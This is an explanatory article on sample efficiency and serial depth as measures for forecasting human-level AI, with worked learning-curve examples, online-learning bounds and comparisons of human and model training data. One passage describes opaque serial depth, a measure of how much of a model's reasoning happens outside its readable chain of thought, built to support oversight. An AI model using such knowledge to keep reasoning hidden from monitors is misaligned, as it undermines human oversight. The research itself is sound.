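# Sample efficiency and serial depth as measures of progress toward human-level AI

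## What the two measures are and why forecasters use them

Sample efficiency and serial depth are two measures that people cite when they argue about how soon AI will match humans at mental work. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

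The software engineer Steve Newman noted in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions. By this rough comparison, the teenager is far more sample-efficient. Sudoku can illustrate serial depth. Ten friends can finish a stack of easy puzzles about ten times faster than one person, because they can all work at once. They are little help with one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on the others, even if the total work is the same. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate problems that extra processors can speed up from problems that they can't.

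Some forecasters see slow learning or limited serial depth as the remaining obstacle to human-level AI, and expect it to take a long time to overcome. Others think developers can compensate for both weaknesses with enough data and computing power.

### How a language model learns and runs

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which read and write text as tokens, chunks of about a word or less. These models are neural networks, made of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and passes on a result. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the model learned in training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

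Each layer works on the output of earlier layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network in which the first layers may detect edges and deeper ones combine edges into faces. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a standard language model, each pass produces one token, which the model adds to the text so far before running again on the longer text.

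Within a layer, different processors can do a huge number of multiplications at the same time, but layer 20 can't start until layer 19 has finished. A developer can make a network wider (more units in each layer) or deeper (more layers), but only extra layers add steps that must happen one after another. Liu and colleagues complain that the field usually reports size and computation as single totals, which treat width and depth as interchangeable. A standard model also uses the same number of layers for each token, whether it is writing a hard proof or a shopping list.

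Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each error the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But Newman estimates that each attempt yields only about one bit of information, pass or fail. Learning at that rate is tolerable when an attempt takes a few seconds, but very slow when each attempt is a month-long project.

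Pretraining and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights. Once the model is in use, its developer normally keeps the weights fixed, and new information reaches it through the context, which consists of the instructions, documents and conversation in its current input and whatever it has written so far. Models can improve at a task from this material alone, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI's 2020 work on GPT-3 examined what a model could do from a few examples in its input, without separate training for each task (*The novelty exposed*, 2026).

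A model can learn through changes to its weights or from material in its context. A change to the weights affects every later use of the model, while material in the context works only as long as it is there. Space in the context is also limited. The million-token window that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had in 2024 holds six or seven ordinary books. One model can therefore have two very different sample efficiencies. It may need a vast number of examples to acquire a skill in pretraining, and then only a handful in its context to adapt that skill to a new case.

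A model also does its longer reasoning in the context. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A model with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the lines of the riddle, and answered that it was the coffee bean.

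Writing things down helps partly because it adds serial steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which information moves only upwards through the layers during a forward pass, and only the token produced at the end goes back in at the bottom. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. In an imaginary model with 100 layers, one forward pass gives a chain of 100 layers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the longest possible chain is 1,000 × 100, or 100,000 layers, though the model may well make poor use of it.

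Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to measure how much of such a chain people can't see. They call this opaque serial depth, the serial depth available between one human-readable output and the next. In the imaginary model, it corresponds to 100 layers, however long the written reasoning grows. They devised the measure to help people oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning, and forecasters have borrowed it.

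### What a forecaster hopes to get from them

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and a timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman instead defines the milestone as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. His definition adds a cost requirement and includes manual work. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give dates years apart because they define the milestone differently.

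Benchmark scores, meaning results on fixed sets of questions or tasks, are the obvious evidence for a timeline, but they have two well-known problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that models now get close to the maximum score within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. The leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on one such test, Humanity's Last Exam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that scores often overstate how well a system does in practice, sometimes because the test questions were in its training data.

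Test scores have a further problem that a better test would not obviously fix. A score measures what a system can do after training, but gives little information about how it got there. Suppose two systems both score 90% on an accounting exam, one after training on 100,000 worked problems and the other after a single textbook. The second has better prospects in a job for which nobody has collected 100,000 worked problems, and a forecaster who cares about nearly all mental work has to care about that kind of job. Sample efficiency is meant to measure this difference between the two systems.

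The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and that models across the field have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. If he is right, rising scores are weaker evidence of approaching human-level AI than they look, since each new skill needs its own supply of expert examples. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had already found it odd to expect human-level AI soon while also betting on reinforcement learning, because a system that learned as people do would make the laborious training of separate skills pointless.

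The same facts can support a shorter timeline. A developer pays for training once and can then spread the cost over billions of uses, as Patel himself points out, so a very inefficient learner may still be a good investment. The research group Forethought looked for data bottlenecks strong enough to stop AI progress from accelerating itself, and was sceptical that any exist. On this view, current algorithms do need a great deal of data, but that may not delay human-level AI.

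Many forecasters extrapolate from the total amount of computation that goes into AI, which doesn't measure serial depth. A company can double that total by buying twice as many chips, but this doesn't shorten a calculation whose steps must wait for each other. Liu and colleagues propose that progress in reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of changing systems will require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. This could be a reason to expect delay, but chain of thought already supplies extra serial steps, so someone who accepts the theory can also conclude that developers have a method that works and only need to extend it.

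A discussion under Newman's January 2025 essay shows how a forecaster might use this. When pressed to name an observation that would move him strongly towards short timelines, one sceptical commenter described a system that could solve harder and harder research problems as it received more serial computation. The gains had to come much faster than those from parallel computation, and the need for human supervision had to stay nearly constant. He included the comparison with parallel computation because a model can raise its score by producing thousands of separate attempts and returning the most common answer, which he did not count as sustained thought.

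### Other yardsticks, and the lack of a standard one here

Forecasters have several better-established measures:

- Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and a study that *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites found it doubling roughly every six months for notable models.
- Task length, or time horizon, is how long a job takes a skilled person when an AI system can complete it about half the time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put its doubling time in software work at about seven months, on evidence from before December 2025.
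- The speed-up of AI research is how many times faster an AI company's researchers work with AI than they would without it.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI uses the evaluator METR's regular time-horizon results alongside its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI also tracks compute efficiency, which is how little compute a learner needs to reach a stated level, whatever data it uses. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, though the uncertainty is very wide. This decline doesn't establish a trend in sample efficiency, because much of the saving may come from better data, and a model can need less compute without needing fewer examples.

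Neither sample efficiency nor serial depth has an official series of this kind, or even an agreed definition.

People don't agree on what to count when measuring sample efficiency. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for improving AI agents, treats the number of training examples and the number of interactions with an environment as separate metrics. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, counts the actions a player needs to solve an environment on first contact, so AI systems can be compared directly with people. A public leaderboard ranks language models that train on small amounts of text, but *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that its scores aren't directly comparable with those of large models, which take different tests and have different training budgets. Newman suspects that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for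 a mix of abilities. Learning to drive and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem, for example, may be different skills.

The nearest thing to a trend comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the Chinese company ByteDance. *EdgeBench* gave five AI models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks and recorded how performance rose with time. It found that learning speed doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025. This is one company's result over less than a year. The study also measures experience in hours, so a system that simply runs faster could look like a better learner.

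Counting layers is not enough to measure serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a layer can contain several operations in sequence, and it is unclear which of them should count as separate layers. The depth also depends on which outputs count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a whole draft over repeated steps, whereas an ordinary model writes token by token. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the estimated upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which can reach 48, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

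In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for what counts as readable and urge AI developers to track and report the resulting depth for their models. For the leading closed models, they cite only an informal remark by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The remark gave no absolute figure.

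## Learning curves and the exact meaning of sample efficiency

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against its amount of experience. In machine learning the vertical axis usually shows the error on new cases, so the curve falls as the learner improves. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which a researcher trains the learner on n examples drawn at random and measures its average error on fresh examples from the same source. Because a lucky draw can distort the result, the researcher averages over many draws of n examples, then repeats the process for other values of n.

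People also use "learning curve" for other plots. One kind, which Viering and Loog call a training curve, shows error against the number of training updates, which may reuse the same few thousand examples many times. Others show error against computing power or model size. Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless without saying what is on the horizontal axis. For sample efficiency, that axis has to show examples or some other unit of experience.

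### Three numbers from one curve

A whole curve is awkward to quote in an argument, so people usually reduce it to one number:

- the number of examples the learner needs to reach a target, such as 10% error
- its performance after a fixed number of examples
- the total number of mistakes it makes along the way, counting from the first example.

The same learners can rank differently depending on which of these numbers we use. Suppose three learners have errors that follow power laws, meaning that the error is proportional to n raised to a negative power. After n examples, Learner A's error is n^-0.5, B's is n^-0.25 and C's is 10n^-0.5. (C's formula gives an error above 100% when n is below 100, so we assume C is always wrong in that range.) A reaches 10% error when n^-0.5 = 0.1, which gives n = 100. B reaches it when n^-0.25 = 0.1, which gives n = 10,000.

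| | Learner A: n^-0.5 | Learner B: n^-0.25 | Learner C: 10n^-0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to reach 10% error | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Examples to reach 1% error | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error after 10,000 examples | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Error after 1,000,000 examples | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Mistakes in the first 10,000 | about 200 | about 1,300 | about 1,900 |
| Mistakes in the first 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | about 42,000 | about 20,000 |

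B needs 100 times as much data as A to reach 10% error, and 10,000 times as much to reach 1%. C needs 100 times as much as A at both targets. B and C are therefore equally efficient at 10% error, but B needs 100 times as much data as C to reach 1%. So "X times less sample-efficient" is meaningless unless the target error is specified. Comparisons of the mistake totals also depend on how many examples are counted. B makes fewer mistakes than C over the first 10,000 examples because it starts better, but more than twice as many over the first million.

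If a learner's error after n examples is a × n^-b, it needs n = (a/e)^(1/b) examples to reach error e. On logarithmic axes this power law is a straight line, with a setting its height and b its steepness. If AI systems have a larger a than people but the same b, e cancels out of the ratio between the numbers of examples they need, so AI systems need the same multiple of human data at every level of skill. If AI systems have a smaller b, that multiple grows as the target error falls.

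*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) shows how much the number of examples a single model needs can vary between tasks. Je and Raffel gave Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's language models, extra training on 30 specialised tasks in fields such as law and medicine, using between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. The model reached human-level performance on some tasks with a few dozen examples but needed thousands for others. Its score before the extra training did not reliably predict which tasks it would learn quickly.

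Je and Raffel summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the model's average performance over all amounts of data up to 5,000 examples. Viering and Loog are wary of this kind of summary because it treats every amount of data as equally likely and can give the same score to a learner that starts well and one that finishes well. The area also depends on the scale of the data axis. Je and Raffel use a logarithmic scale, which gives much more weight to performance with little data.

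### What sets the slope

Real learning curves are often much flatter than the imaginary ones above. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) measured curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. According to Viering and Loog's review, the exponents were between -0.07 and -0.35. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at -0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at -0.07.

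The exponent depended mostly on the subject matter. The network design and training method mainly changed the constant, which shifted the line without changing its slope. If that holds generally, a better design reduces the data a learner needs by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast that need grows as the target error falls. Viering and Loog don't think the evidence is strong enough to settle this. Hestness and colleagues didn't compare power laws with other shapes or measure how well they fitted, and Viering and Loog consider a power law no more than a good candidate.

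Novikov offers a reason why the subject might matter so much. In his simplest model, a learner masters a situation the first time it meets it, so its error rate is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially with n, the number of situations met so far. If a few are common and the rest form a long tail of rare ones, it falls as a power law. For example, the error falls roughly as n^-0.5 when the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k^2, and roughly as n^-0.33 when that frequency is proportional to 1/k^1.5. The learner is the same in both cases, so a flat curve may only mean that the job contains many rare situations.

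Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skill between situations. That is a large omission here, because people are supposed to be good at handling new situations by their similarity to old ones. The model shows that a flat curve doesn't prove the learner is poor, but not that all learners would have the same curve.

Learning curves can also cross, in which case which method is more sample-efficient depends on the amount of data. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with decision trees, which are more flexible, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression ahead when data was scarce and decision trees ahead when it was plentiful.

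### Learning one example at a time

Counting total mistakes has a mathematical theory of its own, called online learning. The examples arrive one at a time, and performance counts from the first. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes it as a series of rounds:

1. The learner receives a question, such as today's weather measurements.
2. It predicts an answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.
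3. It sees the correct answer and suffers a loss. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates its method and goes on to the next round.

The theory assumes nothing about where the questions come from, so an opponent who knows the learner's method may choose them to cause mistakes. If nothing restricts the opponent, learning is impossible, because the opponent can wait for each prediction and then declare the opposite answer correct.

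One way out is to assume that all the correct answers follow a single rule, and that this rule is somewhere on a list the learner has from the start. A mistake bound is then the largest number of mistakes the learner can make on any sequence of questions. The other way out is to drop the assumption that any rule is perfect, and to judge the learner against the best rule on the list. The difference is its regret:

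Regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single rule on the list

If a learner makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the best rule would have made 100, the learner's regret is 30. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The halving algorithm gives a neat mistake bound. A learner might start with 1,024 candidate rules, each of which answers yes or no to every question, and one of which is always right. A naive learner could follow any rule that fits everything so far and switch when that rule fails. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, so the learner makes at most 1,023 mistakes, and Shalev-Shwartz notes that one can construct cases where it makes all of them.

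The halving algorithm takes a vote among all the surviving rules and predicts the majority answer. After seeing the correct answer, it deletes every rule that voted wrongly. It can make at most 10 mistakes, and the proof is short:

1. The algorithm starts with 1,024 rules.
2. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving rules voted for the wrong answer, so it deletes at least half of them.
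3. After M mistakes, at most 1,024/2^M rules survive.
4. The correct rule never votes wrongly, so at least one rule always survives.
5. Therefore 1 ≤ 1,024/2^M, which means that 2^M ≤ 1,024 and M ≤ 10.

For a list of N rules, the same argument gives a bound of log2(N). Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* credits the result to Littlestone (1988). The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the number of examples, so the ten mistakes could be spread over a million rounds if the surviving rules agree on most of the questions.

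When no rule on the list is perfect, a learner can still do well by making its predictions partly random, so that the opponent can't foresee them. Shalev-Shwartz gives a method whose expected regret, meaning its extra mistakes compared with the best rule on the list, is at most the square root of 0.5 × ln(N) × T for N rules and T rounds. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 186 extra mistakes, or just under 2 per 100 predictions. Over a million rounds, the rate falls to about 0.2 per 100.

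### How the prior fixes the need for data

The list of rules is a prior, meaning what the learner knows or assumes before it starts. Its size sets the mistake bound. The halving algorithm makes at most 2 mistakes with four rules on the list, and at most 20 with about a million (2^20).

A learner with no prior would have to allow for every possible pattern of answers. For 1,000 different yes-or-no questions, there are 2^1,000 patterns, and the bound is 1,000 mistakes. The learner could get every question wrong, because the answers it has seen don't rule out either answer to any later question.

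The same proof works for a prior that treats some rules as more likely than others. Each rule gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the rules vote in proportion to their weights. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 1/2^M is left after M mistakes. The correct rule always keeps its weight w, so w ≤ 1/2^M, and the learner makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. Two learners can run this same algorithm and use each answer equally well, but one that starts by giving the correct rule a weight of 1/4 makes at most 2 mistakes, while one that gives it a weight of one in a million may make 19.

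This complicates any comparison of people with machines. A teenager who learns to drive in under 100 hours may have a better way of learning than a driverless car, a better starting point, or both. The hours alone don't show which. A teenager has already spent years watching objects move and people behave, and how to count that experience is a separate problem.

A strong prior can also exclude the correct rule. The halving algorithm can then delete every rule on its list, and the guarantee of few mistakes no longer holds.

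### Data, computation and final skill

One learner can be more sample-efficient than another but less compute-efficient. With 2^100 candidate rules, the halving algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes. But it has to consult about 10^30 rules to make its first prediction, so nobody could run it in this form. A learner that tries one rule at a time does much less work per prediction but may make far more mistakes.

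Researchers don't always distinguish sample efficiency from computational efficiency. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) compared an ordinary language model with a diffusion model, which learns to restore missing tokens. Both trained on the same text, about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The ordinary model did best after 18 passes through the text, while the diffusion model needed 31, and Fraij and Dauncey count this as a sign of the ordinary model's sample efficiency. But each pass reuses the same text, so the extra passes required more computation and no new data.

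The difference in their best scores is better evidence about sample efficiency. The ordinary model reached 6.58 bits per token on unseen text and the diffusion model 7.08 (lower is better). Even this ranking depended on the training schedule. When both ran for 50 passes, well beyond their best point, the diffusion model scored better except at the smaller sizes.

Final skill, the level at which a learner stops improving, is distinct from learning speed. A learner that improves quickly can stop at a lower level than one that improves slowly. If a learner's curve flattens at 2% error, no amount of data will bring it to 1%, so the number of examples it needs to reach 1% is undefined.

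Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a model's size affects both how fast it learns and how well it can eventually perform. In some cases a small model can catch up with a large one by training on more data, but they predict that in others it would fail to catch up even with infinite data. They base this prediction on fitted curves and a simplified mathematical model, since nobody can train a model on infinite data.

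Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, mixing in two artificial tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare. The researchers think that in a small model, updates from common text overwrite what a rare example has taught before the next one arrives. To test this, they kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in batches with longer gaps between, and the models learned less. A count of examples therefore leaves out how long the learner has to retain each one, which also affects learning.

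### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet made sample efficiency the core of a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond what it has practised. In schematic form, each task contributes:

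skill × generalisation / (priors + experience)

Chollet divides by priors and experience because a developer can otherwise get a high score by building the answers into the system or by giving it unlimited practice. A score obtained in either way is little evidence of how well the system would handle something new.

In the full version of the formula, Chollet measures priors and experience on the same scale, as information about the task's solution, which is the shortest program that performs well enough. Suppose one system starts with 20% of that information and gets another 60% from experience, while a second starts with 70% and gets 10%. Other things being equal, they receive the same score, although a comparison of training data alone would rank them far apart.

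These quantities are hard to measure. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. Experience is also hard to measure because he counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful from the first 10 of 100 lessons, only those 10 count as its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them all.

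He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks, at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is then the one that reaches that level with the least experience. He designed his ARC puzzles to assume only knowledge that people may be born with, about objects, purposeful behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples.

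Under Chollet's own rules, a system with more extensive priors than these shouldn't take such a test. That seems to exclude any language model trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model's score can still show how well it does with a few new examples, but not how much of that performance comes from its earlier training.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning skills efficiently, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. It also asks what "efficiency" is supposed to cover. Chollet's formula covers only information efficiency, but he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds that could be added.

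### How often a language model has to meet a fact

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the measurement problem by training every model from scratch on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They trained two transformers, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and two alternative designs, xLSTM and Mamba2, each in a small version with around 200 million parameters and a medium version with around 400 million.

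They estimated how often a fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both of its parts, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. They then tested each model with multiple-choice questions. To test whether a model knew the capital of Uganda, for example, they filled in the same sentence with different cities and checked to which version the model assigned the highest probability.

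Christoph and colleagues rejected an obvious measure, the number of times a fact appears before a model first gets it right, because a model can work out a fact from related ones, and can get it right at one point in training and wrong later. *LMEnt* (2025) found evidence of the second problem in a model with a billion parameters, which during training learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and lost others that had appeared more than a thousand times.

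They instead treated recall as a learning curve, with the number of appearances as the amount of experience, and calculated two numbers from it. One is an average accuracy that gives more weight to rare facts. They sorted facts into groups by frequency and weighted each group by e^(-0.05 × l), where l is the lowest number of appearances in the group. A group that starts at 1 appearance gets a weight of 0.95, and one that starts at 64 gets 0.04.

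The other number, alpha, describes how quickly recall improves. For a fact that appears x times, they fit the formula:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 − (L + c / (1 + x)^alpha)

L and c are the same for all models, and each model has its own alpha. A higher alpha means the model gains more from each appearance. The best fit had L = 0 and c = 0.88, so a model has a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no counted appearances.

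| Design (small → medium) | Accuracy, facts seen under 1,024 times | Accuracy, facts seen 1,024 times or more | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% | 0.084 → 0.098 |
| LLaMA | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% | 0.103 → 0.120 |
| xLSTM | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% | 0.086 → 0.100 |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 0.087 → 0.106 |

Christoph and colleagues conclude that larger models gain most on rare facts. The larger version of all four designs did better on the rarer facts, by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On the common facts, two improved and two got worse. GPT-2 was an exception, gaining more on common facts than on rare ones. Design mattered as well as size, since the small LLaMA had a higher alpha than the medium GPT-2 and xLSTM.

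Alpha controls a slope, so a larger model's advantage depends on the target recall rate. On the fitted curves, the small LLaMA needs about 240 appearances to have a 50% chance of recalling a fact, and the medium one needs about 110. For a 60% chance, they need about 2,100 and 710, so the ratio rises from about two to about three. These figures are rough because the formula fits common facts badly. It gives the small LLaMA a 57% chance at 1,024 appearances, but the model's measured accuracy on facts that appeared at least that often was 89%. Alpha looks more useful for ranking models than for predicting how many appearances a fact needs.

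The counts are also crude, because a sentence can mention an aircraft and its manufacturer without saying that one made the other. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by inserting invented facts into the training text at known rates. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 20 exposures helped about as much as going from 100 to 200. The paper suggests that studies of natural text may overcount exposures, which would make models seem to learn more slowly than they do.

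Christoph and colleagues left open whether their result holds above a billion parameters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at much larger sizes. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, and 74% to 94% within single model families. This is weaker evidence about sample efficiency, because the models were not all trained on the same text, and the number of publications on a topic only approximates how often a particular reference appeared in a model's training text.

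## How much data people and models learn from

People who compare human and machine learning usually start by counting words. Patel does this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, beginning with a guess that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour:

1. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years come to about 105,000 hours.
2. At 2,000 words an hour, that makes about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million.
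3. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.
4. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times.

Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. Published figures for open models give smaller ratios. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which are 74,000 and 180,000 times the human total. These ratios treat each token as a word, but an English token is closer to three-quarters of a word, so counting words would lower them by about a quarter.

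Estimates of the human total vary widely. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated upper and lower limits from published samples of what children hear. His upper limit assumes a million words of speech a month, plus two or three books a week once the person can read, which comes to about 400 million words by age 20. His lower limit assumes 100,000 words a month and no reading, which comes to about 30 million. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13.

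| Human word count | Ratio at 10 trillion tokens | Ratio at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Frank's lower limit) | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 100 million (low estimate for age 13) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 200 million (Patel's total) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (Frank's upper limit) | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 billion (high estimate for age 13) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The figure in the last row is hard to believe. A billion words by age 13 is about 13,000 for every waking hour, and someone talking without a pause says about 9,000 an hour. One reason to prefer the low counts is that, as Frank points out, a child who hears much less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

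The count for models has a bigger problem because it measures how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to match a person at a particular skill. In 2023 Frank put the gap between models and people at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, when the training sets he listed held 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens. The ratio has risen since then because training sets have grown, but that doesn't mean models have become worse learners. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens also knows more facts, in more languages, than any person does, so the ratio doesn't compare how much data each needs to learn the same things.

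The ratio of a model's data to a person's can be much smaller when the comparison is made at a fixed skill. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Olsson and colleagues that the internal mechanisms required for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times a person's 200 million words. But these mechanisms mostly continue patterns that appeared earlier in the input, which is a much simpler skill than learning a board game.

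### Evolution as earlier training

A common objection is that a baby doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped its brain over hundreds of millions of years. Frank lists this as one possible explanation for the gap. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that lets them acquire it quickly.

Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and so needs only 2 bits. A newborn therefore can't have inherited anything like a full set of trained weights. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the brain builds its equivalent of weights during life.

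His argument limits how much information evolution could have passed on, but people could still, in principle, inherit more than they get from all the words they meet while growing up. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so 200 million words contain about a billion bits, and the genome has room for six billion. Ten trillion tokens contain about 40 trillion bits, nearly 7,000 times what the genome can hold, so evolution can't have supplied the contents of a training corpus, though it may have supplied a very good prior.

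The Russian news report *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) describes a recent study in *Science* in which a team led by Uri Hasson of Princeton University examined how far a learner can get with no inherited knowledge of language. The team built a separate model for each of eight children and trained it only on recordings of the speech around that child during the first 1,000 days of life. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece from those before it. Each model went through the recordings in order and reviewed each day's material at the end of that day, to imitate what the brain does during sleep.

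The models took about one simulated year to recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children. Models that received only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the nightly repetition did poorly even with plenty of speech.

This is good evidence that a learner without innate linguistic knowledge can acquire early vocabulary from the amount of speech a child hears. However, recognising a word's sound is only part of knowing the word, and a model that only hears speech cannot connect the word "cup" with the object. The nightly repetition also required extra computation.

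### What the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point in 2024 by estimating how much data a child receives through sight. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours by age four. That gives about 1.15 million gigabytes, more than 50 times the 20,000 gigabytes in a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

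LeCun's figure for each fibre is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues (2006) suggest about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his figure. Both eyes also see much the same scene. If the two eyes together deliver 12 million bits a second, a child receives about 2,400 trillion bits by age 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 160 trillion bits, so the child still receives 15 times as much data.

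Patel instead converts sensory experience into tokens and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. By his figures, models learn from between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as people. The two methods give such different answers because most of what the eye sends is repetition, such as the same room a moment later, and there is no agreed way to count only the useful part.

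Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reply by pointing to people who lack a sense. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he warns that the calculation is controversial. Yet deafblind people and people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. On these rough figures, a deafblind child receives at most 12 trillion bits by age 12, and the 40-trillion-token corpus contains at least 13 times as much.

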